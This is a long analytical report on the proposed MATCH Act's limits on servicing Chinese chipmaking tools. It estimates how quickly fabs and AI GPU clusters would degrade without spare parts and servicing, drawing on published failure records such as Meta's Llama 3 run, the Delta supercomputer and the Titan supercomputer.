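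The MATCH Act would create a test of how fast chipmaking tools in China wear out when their makers stop servicing them. Members of both parties introduced it in the House and the Senate on 2 April 2026. According to Rep. Baumgartner's office (*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*), it covers every fab belonging to SMIC, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory-chip maker CXMT or their subsidiaries. It would also ban sales of immersion scanners and certain etching tools to anyone in China.

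The original bill came close to a complete ban on servicing tools already installed in the covered fabs. The US Congress text directs American officials to persuade allies to require a licence for all such servicing and to adopt a policy of refusing those licences. ASML would also have to stop supplying spare parts, according to IO+.

Legislators began to soften this within weeks. A US House of Representatives committee text (2026) kept the presumption of refusal for exports but asked only that servicing require a licence. The committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The version negotiators had settled on by December also requires US permission for servicing.

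A licence requirement could amount to anything from a total ban to no practical restriction, depending on how often the Commerce Department approves applications. Fuller's account of 2023 suggests that the department might approve them often. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) cites observers who think Washington may grant servicing licences because a large drop in Chinese chip production could raise prices worldwide.

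Under the bill, the Commerce Department would apply American controls to allied companies' tools if allies did not adopt matching rules within 150 days. If the bill became law on 20 December 2026, the deadline would be 19 May 2027, and the 90-day extension in the original text could move it to 17 August. Chinese fabs would have five to eight months to buy parts, compared with the few weeks YMTC had.

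The bill would affect many machines. Faisal attributes the count of 343 immersion scanners to the consultancy CTS. ASML's China head once said the company had around 1,400 lithography and measuring machines in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*. The 600 in that title came from a mistranslation.

Many of the scanners are fairly new. The House committee found that most of the immersion systems ASML sold in 2024 went to China, and IO+ reports that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. Newer scanners should have little long-term wear in the first years of a ban, but their laser chambers and other consumables will wear out as quickly as those in older machines.

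IO+ estimates that ASML could lose $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue. If that is a yearly figure for about 1,400 machines, Chinese customers spend $700,000 to $1.1 million a year on each. The average is crude, since it mixes scanners with simpler measuring tools and probably includes upgrades, but it suggests that the machines need a lot of parts and labour.

The Dutch government opposes the bill. On 18 November 2026 Stanciuc reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson had called measures reaching beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reported that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. If the bill passes, the Netherlands will formally ask Washington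 not to enforce it. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

China also objects to the plan to put the MATCH Act and two related bills into the annual defence bill. Beijing condemned it in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). IO+ reports that China has also adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could therefore be unable to obey both US and Chinese law.

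None of this had stopped the MATCH Act by early December. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval negotiators needed and that they expected to release the defence package within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act was likely to become law, but Congress had not yet passed this bill as of 4 December.

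### How long the tools would last

Six forecasts bear on what would happen to Chinese fabs without servicing. Only three give a date.

| Forecast | Made | Reasoning given | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC scales down "sooner or later" if it cannot fix its tools (Tom's Hardware) | October 2022 | Engineers gone, skills of YMTC's staff unknown | None obvious |
| Some ASML machines inoperable from 2025 (press reports) | August 2024 | Licences for maintenance and parts would lapse | Anonymous sources, during US pressure on the Dutch |
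| Fabs "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months" (Patel and colleagues) | October 2024 | American content in almost all tools would let Washington stop sales and service | Arguing for tighter controls |
| Advanced lithography machines significantly degraded after one year (CNAS) | 2025 | One unnamed expert says ASML maintains them about every six months | Arguing for closing the servicing loophole |
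| Higher costs and slower expansion first, with lines still running (TrendForce) | 2026 | Outsiders would struggle to copy parts, software and settings | Sells market research to the industry |
| Fabs "could grind to a halt" (Faisal) | November 2026 | ASML would need licences it could not get | None obvious |

None of these forecasts is based on published data about how often the tools fail, how long their parts last or how many spares Chinese fabs hold. ASML must have very good data on failures and parts, but it has a large business to protect. Its public argument, made by its finance chief, Roger Dassen, is that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. Critics cited by IO+ say similarly that Chinese chipmakers could respond to a servicing freeze by taking their scanners apart and copying them.

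The six-month forecast is the most precise and the easiest to check with arithmetic. If "inoperable" means that only a tenth of the tools still work after six months, and tools fail randomly at a constant rate, the average tool would last 11 weeks. That is hard to believe of machines that reportedly go about six months between maintenance visits, even if resident staff make small repairs in between.

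If fabs had no spares, a part that wears out on schedule could make the forecast roughly right for lithography. Suppose 343 scanners have laser chambers that last a year, with the remaining lives spread evenly. Without spares, half the scanners would stop within six months and all of them within a year. But normal running uses only 343 chambers a year, so a stock of 700 would keep every scanner going for about two years, and the decline would then take a third. Fabs that used their scanners half as much could double both periods, but would halve their output.

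How long the tools keep working depends mainly on the stock of spare parts, and Chinese fabs have had years of warning in which to build one. They could also rebuild old chambers, or use Chinese-made light sources if these become available. The forecast that fabs would be inoperable within six months therefore looks much too early, and the forecast of significant degradation within a year is possible but probably early too. A fab with a year or two of spares would more likely lose yield on its most advanced chips in the second or third year and keep producing older chips for much longer. This judgement rests on scattered evidence, and an unexpected software lock could make it badly wrong.

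In the longer term, new Chinese scanners could replace those that fail. Fuller was sceptical in 2023 about repeated reports that a Chinese scanner was about to appear. By August 2026, TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) reported a plan to make about five immersion machines that year and 20 in 2027, with SMIC among the first customers. China imported 95 DUV systems in 2025, so the planned output is far below what its fabs want for expansion.

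Replacing losses takes fewer machines. By the leakage formula, if 5 percent of scanners failed for good each year, 20 new ones a year would sustain a fleet of 400, more than China's 343 immersion machines from ASML. Five a year would sustain only 100. The Chinese-made replacements would also have to print the finest layers well enough, and no one has yet shown that they can do so in mass production.

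## Failure records from working GPU clusters

Companies that run large GPU clusters have published far more about equipment failures than Iranian airlines or Chinese chipmakers have. But most of these companies count interrupted jobs, while the owner of a cluster cut off from spare parts and servicing would care more about how many GPUs had failed permanently. Engineers at one American supercomputer logged thousands of serious GPU errors for each GPU they replaced.

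### What can break

A large AI server usually holds eight GPUs. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the Korean infrastructure company Lablup describes a cluster of 63 such servers built around the B200, a recent Nvidia GPU. Each B200 has a processor and 192 gigabytes of stacked memory, made of thin chips piled beside the processor. Technicians cannot detach this memory, so if it develops a permanent fault, they lose the whole GPU.

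Fast links called NVLink connect the eight GPUs inside a server. Network cards connect the server to the rest of the cluster through switches and cables. Many of the longer cables are optical, with a small laser module at each end. The server also has ordinary processors, memory and drives, and it depends on power supplies and cooling.

### Why one fault stops a whole job

In each training step, every GPU does its share of the calculation, and the GPUs then combine their results before the next step begins. If one GPU stops, the others are stuck waiting for its results. The operators, or their software, then swap in a spare server and restart the job from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week while training a model on 60 servers, with four more kept ready as spares.

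If devices fail independently at a constant rate, and any one failure stops the job, then

job's mean time to failure = one device's mean time to failure ÷ number of devices

Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, cite an estimate that if each network link lasts five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs will probably fail in less than half an hour (the formula gives 26 minutes). A job can therefore stop dozens of times a day, even though 82 percent of the original links would still work after a year if nobody replaced any.

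### The Llama 3 run

The most quoted record comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the Nvidia generation before the B200, and classified every interruption over 54 days by cause. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, or about one unexpected interruption every three hours. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

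The largest category, with 148 interruptions, was "faulty GPU". The cluster accumulated 16,384 × 54/365, or about 2,424, GPU-years of running, so the annualized rate of these interruptions is

148 ÷ 2,424 = 6.1 percent

Another 72 interruptions came from the GPUs' stacked memory. Including them brings the total to 220 and the rate to 9.1 percent, the source of the often repeated claim that about 9 percent of GPUs fail each year.

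These rates use Meta's counts because one of its printed percentages is wrong. The paper lists the 148 faulty-GPU events as 30.1 percent of the total, but 148 of 419 is 35.3 percent. The counts for all the categories add up to 419, so the error is probably in the percentage. The same error lowers the paper's figure for all GPU-related causes to 58.7 percent, when it should be 64 percent.

The 6.1 and 9.1 percent rates are based on how often the job stopped, not how many GPUs died, so one bad GPU that stopped the job three times would count as three events. "Faulty GPU" describes why the job stopped, and Meta did not publish what happened to the GPU afterwards. It may have worked again after a reset, or gone back to Nvidia. According to the trade news site Data Center Dynamics, staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the rest. That shows how well Meta had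 automated its restarts, but not how many GPUs survived, because software can restart a job without the faulty GPU whether or not that GPU still works.

The count could also be too low, because it leaves out GPUs that failed a health check before joining the job and any that failed while in a spare server.

Despite the many interruptions, Meta's run achieved more than 90 percent effective training time, so the average interruption, planned or unplanned, lost less than 17 minutes.

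*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a larger job of about 32,000 GPUs, compared with 3.8 in the Llama 3 run. Faulty GPU computation, once the top cause, accounted for only 7.4 percent of the larger job's interruptions. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 0.8 percent of GPUs a year, far below Meta's 6.1 percent.

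Part of that improvement came from engineers fixing specific faults. But they also credit "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs", which lowers the interruption rate by taking faulty GPUs out of service and doesn't keep any more GPUs working.

### Job size and bad months

Meta also runs two research clusters that many teams share, with roughly 24,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues analysed 11 months of the clusters' records in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024). Hardware failures hit fewer than 1 percent of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 19 percent of GPU running time, because a job on many GPUs has more chances to fail.

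Jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for 7.9 hours on average before a failure. The table applies the formula above to that figure.

| GPUs in the job | Mean time to failure |
|---|---|
| 8 | 42 days |
| 1,024 | 7.9 hours (measured) |
| 16,384 | 30 minutes |

The Llama 3 job, which used 16,384 newer GPUs, ran about six times longer between unexpected interruptions than the last row implies. The difference in hardware generations may explain part of the gap. Another part may come from comparing one customer's well-tuned job with many teams' experiments.

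The most useful finding for estimating attrition is that the failure rate varied sevenfold over time, from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. A 54-day sample like Meta's could easily have fallen in a period when the rate was low or high. Even at the highest rate, a 1,024-GPU job would run for about 11 hours before a failure, so the 7.9-hour figure probably includes kinds of failure that the server counts leave out.

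Older records are less precise. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports one to two GPU failures a week during the training of the BLOOM model on 384 GPUs. That is 14 to 27 percent a year. The survey also cites more than 40 interruptions in two weeks when Meta trained its OPT model on 992 A100s. Neither figure separates dead GPUs from ones that needed a restart.

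### GPUs that staff actually replaced

The best evidence on permanent failures comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) searched Delta's system logs for error codes that can stop a job and usually need an engineer's attention. The logs covered 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. The paper also reports how many GPUs the staff replaced.

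| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-years observed | 1,099 | 243 |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Errors per replacement | 3,705 | 911 |
| Replacements per year | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The four A100s would no longer start up. The two H100s had memory errors that the GPU could not repair.

Most memory errors don't lead to a GPU being replaced. Nvidia builds spare rows into the memory, and after an uncorrectable error the GPU can switch to one of them at its next reset. If that fails, it can often shut down the affected program and avoid the bad area. Delta's H100s had 24 uncorrectable memory errors. One of these methods worked for 92 percent of them, and there were two replacements. If the same share applied to the 72 memory interruptions in the Llama 3 run, Meta would have needed six new GPUs.

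Many of the other errors were not really hardware faults. About 60 percent of the A100 errors were failed memory accesses, which a bug in a user's program can also cause.

Six replacements are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Pooling both types gives 0.45 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1 percent if the failures were independent. The H100 rate alone could be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 percent.

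Delta's GPUs were also under less strain than those in a training cluster. They were busy only 41 to 51 percent of the time, and liquid cooling kept them at about 40°C on average. If GPUs wear out in proportion to their working hours, a cluster that ran constantly would lose about twice as many.

H100s seem to run longer between errors than A100s. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that H100s have twice the mean time to failure, and Delta's H100 servers went 292 hours between critical errors, compared with 154 for its A100 servers. Yet Delta's staff replaced H100s at about twice the rate of A100s. They replaced only two H100s, so the difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to infer permanent failure rates from interruption rates.

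Faults that leave the hardware intact still take servers out of use temporarily. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Delta study, covered 1,168 GPUs over 855 days, including a third, less powerful type. It found that the average GPU server was available 99.5 percent of the time, and estimated that to keep running, a large job would need 5 to 20 percent more GPUs than it used. The later version reports availability of 99.4 percent for A100 servers and 99.3 percent for H100 servers, and estimates that a large job would need 5 percent more GPUs.

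Operators tend to keep a share of spare servers close to the lower figure. The K2 team had four spares, about 7 percent of the number in use, and Lablup's cluster had three for 60. These spares fill in for servers that are waiting for a reset or repair. In a cut-off, they would also be the owner's first stock of parts.

### Failures that needed the vendor

IBM's record is closer to what an owner cut off from spare parts and servicing would face. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes faults in Vela, a cluster IBM built in its cloud in 2022 to train its own models. Between 2 and 5 percent of servers had a hardware failure each month, a figure also cited in *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Many of these failures needed repair by the vendor.

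Over a year, that is 24 to 60 failures per 100 servers. If each server had eight GPUs and every failure were a dead GPU, 3 to 7.5 percent of GPUs would die each year. The true rate must be lower, because some failures involved other parts and some needed no new part. IBM's most common fault was a slowdown of the PCIe link, which connects a GPU to the rest of its server, and a reset fixed at least 95 percent of these slowdowns.

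"Many" is frustratingly vague, because these are the failures that a ban on servicing would leave unrepaired. The vendor might have replaced a GPU, reseated a cable, or loaded new firmware. If an owner were cut off from servicing, its own technicians could learn to do some of that work.

Repair records from another operator show how much diagnosis matters. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure*, studied 72,550 repair tickets from four years on one AI training platform. They do not report the number of machines, so a failure rate can't be calculated. Faults confined to one layer of the system, such as the hardware or the firmware, took an average of 5.5 days to resolve, while those involving all four layers took 36.5 days.

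At IBM's failure rates, at most about 1 percent of servers would be out of use at any time if each repair took 5.5 days, and 2 to 6 percent if each took 36.5 days. Losing the maker's diagnostic help could therefore idle several percent of a cluster by slowing repairs, even if every machine could eventually be fixed.

### What ByteDance's numbers can and cannot tell

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has released some of the largest failure datasets, but none shows how often GPUs fail permanently. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) covers three months of incidents in every language-model training job on the company's platform. It divides them into failures with a clear error message, failures without one, such as hangs and slowdowns, and 9,582 restarts that engineers made on purpose, mostly to change their code.

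*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 38,236 failures with a clear sign and 5,948 without one to a cluster of 9,600 GPUs. The incidents came from all the training jobs on the platform, and many were software errors, so dividing the total by 9,600, which gives more than four failures per GPU in three months, would overstate how often the hardware failed.

A newer ByteDance dataset separates the causes. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines maintenance tickets from a cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. Hardware accounted for 41 percent of the tickets, so most tickets had other causes: software accounted for 46 percent, and the building's power, cooling or other facilities for 13 percent.

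### New hardware fails more at first

Delta followed the early part of the bathtub curve. Critical errors came every nine minutes across the system during testing and every 84 minutes in regular operation. Staff replaced faulty hardware during the tests, and those replacements are not among the six in the later record. After the tests, the error rate showed no clear trend, so the Delta data contain no sign of wear-out yet.

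Microsoft had similar trouble with accelerators (GPUs and similar AI chips) from an unnamed early product generation. In *SIGMA* (2025), Microsoft Research reports 5.52 disruptions a day on a cluster of more than 1,600 accelerators when it was first deployed. Half of the jobs on more than 1,440 accelerators failed within 2.67 hours. Many jobs failed in their first 5 to 20 minutes, which suggests that some servers were already faulty when the jobs started.

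Within months Microsoft had a job on 2,048 accelerators running for more than 79 hours without interruption. Its engineers tested each server before giving it work, automated the handling of faults, and cut the time to return a faulty server to service from 116 hours to 12. The faster return depended on quick hardware repair by Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Some of the faults were undocumented, and these are the hardest to solve without the maker's help.

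Lablup's B200s were also new. The cluster had 17 failure events in 55 days, or 22 per 100 GPUs a year, compared with 17 unexpected interruptions per 100 GPUs a year in the Llama 3 run, which used H100s. Because Lablup had so few events, the 95 percent interval for its rate runs from 13 to 36, so B200s may fail no more often than H100s.

Ten of the 17 events came with an error code from the GPU. For all ten, Nvidia's prescribed first step is to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server, none of which requires a new part. A GPU that keeps producing the same code may eventually need replacing.

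A ban that began just after a cluster was built would leave its owner without replacements during this early period. If the ban began two years later, the maker would already have replaced most of the bad units.

### A few bad machines cause much of the trouble

For 73 days, Lablup's operators recorded which servers they held back from jobs. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions, and two of the three were repeatedly slow rather than broken. On the 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers. At Delta, one GPU produced 99 percent of the memory errors that the hardware could not contain.

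Dividing errors by the number of GPUs therefore exaggerates how many GPUs are bad. If an operator retires the worst few machines, the error rate can drop sharply while the fraction of GPUs that work hardly changes. Delta's very low replacement rate is also consistent with only a few GPUs being bad.

The exceptions are faults that affect the whole system at once. The earlier Delta study lists eight system-wide outages, none caused by a GPU. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

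### Network, power and other parts

Meta's counts also give rough interruption rates for parts other than GPUs. The 16,384 GPUs were in 2,048 servers, which makes about 303 server-years.

| Part | Interruptions in 54 days | Per 100 servers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 12 |
| Network cards | 7 | 2.3 |
| Solid-state drives | 3 | 1.0 |
| Power supplies | 3 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary processors | 2 | 0.7 |
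| System memory | 2 | 0.7 |

These rates have the same weakness as the GPU rates, since a loose cable and a failed one both stop the job. The rates for power supplies are probably too low, because servers usually have more than one and a supply can fail without stopping the job.

Lablup reprints ByteDance's breakdown of faults in clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs. GPU memory errors made up 38.9 percent of faults, network cards that the system stopped detecting made up 5.7 percent, and optical cables made up 0.9 percent.

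Network parts can also decline without failing. Ferrero and colleagues describe links that slow down for minutes or hours because of heat, ageing optics or faulty cards, often without setting off an alarm. One slow link can delay every GPU in the job. In their simulations, rerouting traffic around slow links made training up to five times faster than leaving the routes unchanged. An owner short of optical modules could use rerouting software to get more use out of worn ones.

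This evidence does not suggest that ordinary parts would shut down a cluster cut off from spares before the GPUs did. Several companies make network cables, drives and power supplies, and a smuggler could find them more easily than the latest GPUs. Specialized switches and cooling parts might be harder to replace, and the published counts are not detailed enough to show how often they fail.

### How high the permanent failure rate could be

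The next table puts all the rates on one scale, assuming eight GPUs per server where the source counts servers. Only the two replacement rows are counts of permanent failures.

| Record | What was counted | Events per 100 GPUs a year | Who repaired it | New part needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | All unexpected interruptions | 17 | Meta, mostly by automatic restart | Not reported |
| Llama 3 | "Faulty GPU" interruptions | 6.1 | Meta | Not reported |
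| Llama 3 | "Faulty GPU" and stacked-memory interruptions | 9.1 | Meta | Not reported |
| 32,000-GPU job | All interruptions | 10 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 32,000-GPU job | Faulty GPU computation | 0.8 | Operator isolated bad GPUs | Not reported |
| Meta research clusters | Server failures, lowest to highest | 11 to 80 | Not reported | Not reported |
| BLOOM | GPU failures | 14 to 27 | Not reported | Not reported |
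| IBM | Servers with a hardware failure | 3 to 7.5 | Often the vendor | Sometimes; share unknown |
| Delta A100s | Critical errors | 1,349 | Site staff or automatic recovery | Very rarely |
| Delta A100s | GPUs replaced | 0.4 | Site staff | Yes |
| Delta H100s | Critical errors | 749 | Site staff or automatic recovery | Very rarely |
| Delta H100s | GPUs replaced | 0.8 | Site staff | Yes |
| Lablup's B200s | Failure events | 22 | Operators | Not at first, for the ten with a code |
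| Microsoft's new accelerators | Disruptions soon after deployment | Up to 126 | Microsoft, partly through Azure | Not reported |

The high estimate for permanent GPU failures is 9 percent a year, which assumes that every GPU and stacked-memory interruption in the Llama 3 run was a different GPU failing permanently. IBM's record gives a similar maximum of 7.5 percent. The rate could be higher in a hot or badly run cluster, and BLOOM's figures look worse, but such a cluster would have to be unusual. The low estimate is Delta's rate of roughly half a percent.

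The true failure rate is probably nearer the low end, at perhaps 1 to 3 percent a year for GPUs that have survived their first months. Doubling Delta's rate to allow for heavier use gives about 1 percent. If a third of IBM's server failures were dead GPUs, which is a guess, IBM's rate would be 1 to 2.5 percent. Neither calculation is strong, and the first depends largely on a count of six replaced GPUs.

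An owner cut off from spares and servicing could also lose GPUs at a different rate than operators replace them today. An operator with a warranty may send back a GPU that malfunctions once a week, while an owner who can't get another would keep it and accept the restarts. But a fault that Nvidia can fix with new firmware would be permanent for an owner who can't get the firmware. The published records do not show which effect is larger. They also cover at most two and a half years of any one GPU's life, which is too short to show when wear begins.

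## How many GPUs survive years of use

The best longer record comes from Titan, a scientific supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 until 2019. It had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, one in each node, or small server. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyses more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation, about 75 times as much as the Delta record covers.

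Titan was also busier than Delta. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* reports that the US Department of Energy expected users to fill 90 percent of Titan's computing hours, though some jobs left the GPUs idle. Halfway through Titan's life, the laboratory replaced about half of the machine's GPUs because of a manufacturing fault.

### Two good years and a bad circuit board

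Before Titan passed its final tests, excess gold in the connectors between its processors and GPUs reacted with the solder and cracked it. Titan had about 20,000 of these connectors, according to Oak Ridge Today. HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification* reports that Titan completed 92 to 93 percent of its stress tests but needed 95.

After that, the machine did better than expected. A double-bit error is a memory fault that the GPU can detect but not correct, and it always crashes the program. In *Reliability Lessons Learned From GPU Experience With The Titan Supercomputer*, Tiwari, Gupta and colleagues counted about one a week across the whole machine from June 2013 to February 2015. Oak Ridge had expected a failure every day. Even if each of those errors had meant a dead GPU, the permanent failure rate would have been 0.3 percent a year. Anyone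 who assumed that rate would stay constant would have predicted that 98 percent of the GPUs would survive six years.

GPU failures on Titan began to rise in July 2015. Double-bit errors ended 47 jobs in the first two months of 2016, compared with 58 in all of 2015. At the peak, Titan was losing 12 nodes a day. If each loss meant a dead GPU, its GPUs were failing at a rate of 23 percent a year, 80 times the early rate.

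By late 2016 Oak Ridge, Nvidia and Titan's builder, Cray, had traced the failures to a manufacturing fault on the card that carries the GPU. The GPU chips were sound. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) identifies the failing parts as resistors. Technicians could not easily repair the cards, so Oak Ridge had to replace them.

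Oak Ridge was in a position somewhat like that of a buyer under embargo because Nvidia no longer made the K20X. Oak Ridge had replaced about 8,500 GPUs by early 2017 and 9,500 by July, using cards that were found or newly made. Nvidia used a model based on each GPU's age, location and exposure to heat to choose which ones to replace. At the peak, the model identified more than 90 percent of the GPUs that failed. An owner cut off from Nvidia would have lacked both the new cards and the model.

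### Counting GPUs that left before they failed

In July 2017, 9,188 of Titan's original GPUs (49 percent) were still in place. This understates how many survived, because Oak Ridge had also removed thousands of cards that still worked.

Min and colleagues studied 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Double-bit errors put 3,093 of them out of service, and another 1,127 lost their connection to the node's main processor, which engineers call falling off the bus. The other 15,099 had neither failure during the study. About 22 percent failed in total, but this isn't the long-term failure rate, because many of the 15,099 left the study early and might have failed later.

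Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods, widely used in medical research, for estimating how long units last when some leave the study before failing or are still working when it ends. Statisticians call those units censored. The methods count each unit only for as long as it is under observation.

Suppose an operator starts with 100 GPUs and two fail in the first year. The operator then removes 48 working ones, and five of the remaining 50 fail in the second year. Counting only the failures gives a survival rate of 93 percent. Counting every removal as a failure gives 45 percent. Survival analysis takes the share that survived each year, among GPUs still in use, and multiplies:

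(98/100) × (45/50) = 88 percent

The general version, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies together the values of 1 − d/n from each time a unit fails, where d is the number of failures at that time and n is the number of units then in use.

Titan's GPUs could fail by falling off the bus or by having a double-bit error. A GPU that falls off the bus in its third year can't go on to have a double-bit error in its fifth. Min, Wang and Chen (2026) call these competing risks in *SSH-Net*, a newer study of the same data. One simple approach is to estimate each kind of failure separately and count GPUs that failed the other way as having left the study early.

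These methods assume that the GPUs an operator removed would have failed at the same rate as those that stayed. That assumption does not hold at Oak Ridge, which removed the GPUs most likely to fail. Comparing GPUs only with others in similar positions reduces the bias, because position helped determine which ones Oak Ridge replaced.

### The coolest GPUs lasted longest

Each of Titan's 200 cabinets had three stacked cages of GPUs, with the cooling unit at the bottom. Tiwari and colleagues found that GPUs in the top cage were on average more than 10°F (about 6°C) hotter than those in the bottom cage. The 2023 estimates imply that a GPU in the bottom cage took about 1.8 times as long to develop a double-bit error as one in the top cage, and about twice as long to fall off the bus.

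Height also mattered within a cage. In each group of four GPUs, one pair had lives about a fifth shorter than the other pair. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) places the shorter-lived pair above the other. The 2023 study places it below, which would mean that the cooler GPUs failed first, so the 2025 description is probably right.

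The 2023 study fitted Weibull curves to both kinds of failure, and its published estimates are enough to calculate rough survival rates. In an average cabinet, the share of GPUs that reach age t without either failure is about

exp(−(t/a)^5) × [0.41 + 0.59·exp(−(t/b)^7.1)]

Here a is the characteristic life, in years, for falling off the bus, and b is the same for double-bit errors. In the coolest position a is 13 and b is 8.1, while in the hottest a is 5.1 and b is 3.7. The exponents, which are values of β, are both far above 1, so these GPUs were wearing out. The 0.41 is the share of GPUs that hardly ever had double-bit errors, perhaps because their resistors were sound.

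| Position | Surviving 3 years | Surviving 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom cage, lower GPUs | over 99% | 92% |
| Bottom cage, upper GPUs | over 99% | 70% |
| Middle cage, lower GPUs | 99% | 49% |
| Middle cage, upper GPUs | 96% | 24% |
| Top cage, lower GPUs | 95% | 23% |
| Top cage, upper GPUs | 82% | 5% |
| Average | 95% | 43% |

In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke read similar figures for the bottom cage off a chart in the Oak Ridge study. He reports more than 95 percent survival at three years. At six years, survival was above 90 percent for the lower GPUs and above 60 percent for the upper ones.

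With no replacements, Titan would have had about 95 percent of its original GPUs left after three years, 80 percent after four, 60 percent after five and 43 percent after six. The six-year figures for the upper cages are the least certain, because Oak Ridge had already removed many of the GPUs there. The average may also be too low for an owner who couldn't get replacements. These failures often led to replacement, but not always, and such an owner would keep using a card that crashed now and then.

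### Why the average rate misleads

Min and colleagues' data contain 4,220 failures over 100,000 GPU-years, or about 4 percent a year. At that constant rate, almost 80 percent of the GPUs would survive six years, nearly twice the share in the table. The average is so low because it includes the early years, when few GPUs failed, and the running time of the new cards.

A stock of spares would have run out just as suddenly. 300 spare cards would have lasted more than five years at one failure a week, but only 25 days at 12 a day. Cannibalization would not have helped much either, because each node had one GPU and the GPUs were the parts that were failing. Local repair might have helped, since the chips on the dead cards were sound, and an owner with thousands of such cards and no other source would have had a strong reason to learn to replace resistors.

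Oak Ridge also changed its job scheduling to work around the original GPUs it could not replace. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 original GPUs would run for an average of 11 hours before a failure, compared with 57 hours on new ones. From July 2017 they steered the largest jobs towards the new GPUs. Those jobs' share of failures from double-bit errors fell from about 55 percent to 32 percent by early 2018. A sanctioned owner could do the same by identifying its most reliable GPUs and reserving them for its most important work.

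Titan's first two years look a lot like Delta's record, in which staff replaced about half a percent of GPUs a year. But Titan's failures peaked after three and a half years in service, and Delta's longest record covers two and a half years, so Delta's low rate doesn't rule out a fault like Titan's in newer GPUs.

It is unclear how likely such a fault is. Oak Ridge had to rework Titan's GPUs three times, twice for the mechanical assembly and once for the circuit boards, but Titan was one of the first large GPU supercomputers. Its successor, Summit, had more than 27,000 GPUs and ran from 2018 to 2024. Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge had to buy a second set.

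### An anonymous quotation

Many people believe AI GPUs wear out much faster than this. Shilov's 2024 article *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reported that a GPU in a busy data centre typically survives one to two years, and three at most. The claim came from Tech Fund, an investor's social media account, which quoted an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Shilov said the architect's identity could not be verified but thought the claim had merit, because modern GPUs give off 700 watts of heat or more.

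Goedecke traced the quotation to Tech Fund's posts and noticed that similar screenshots came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders for interviews. If this one did too, the architect had a financial reason to sound confident. The architect is also tentative, saying "I think the lifespan will be three years at most", and gives no failure counts.

Shilov's own article gives evidence against the claim. It takes the rate of about 9 percent a year from Meta's Llama 3 run and multiplies it by three to get 27 percent. That rate counts interruptions, so it is only an upper limit on permanent failures. Even at 27 percent, nearly three quarters of the GPUs would outlast the supposed three-year maximum.

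Another check comes from Delta, where staff replaced four of 448 A100s during the two and a half years of records. If GPU lifetimes were spread evenly between one and three years, about 325 would have died in that time. Delta's GPUs were busy only about half the time, but that seems unlikely to explain an eightyfold difference.

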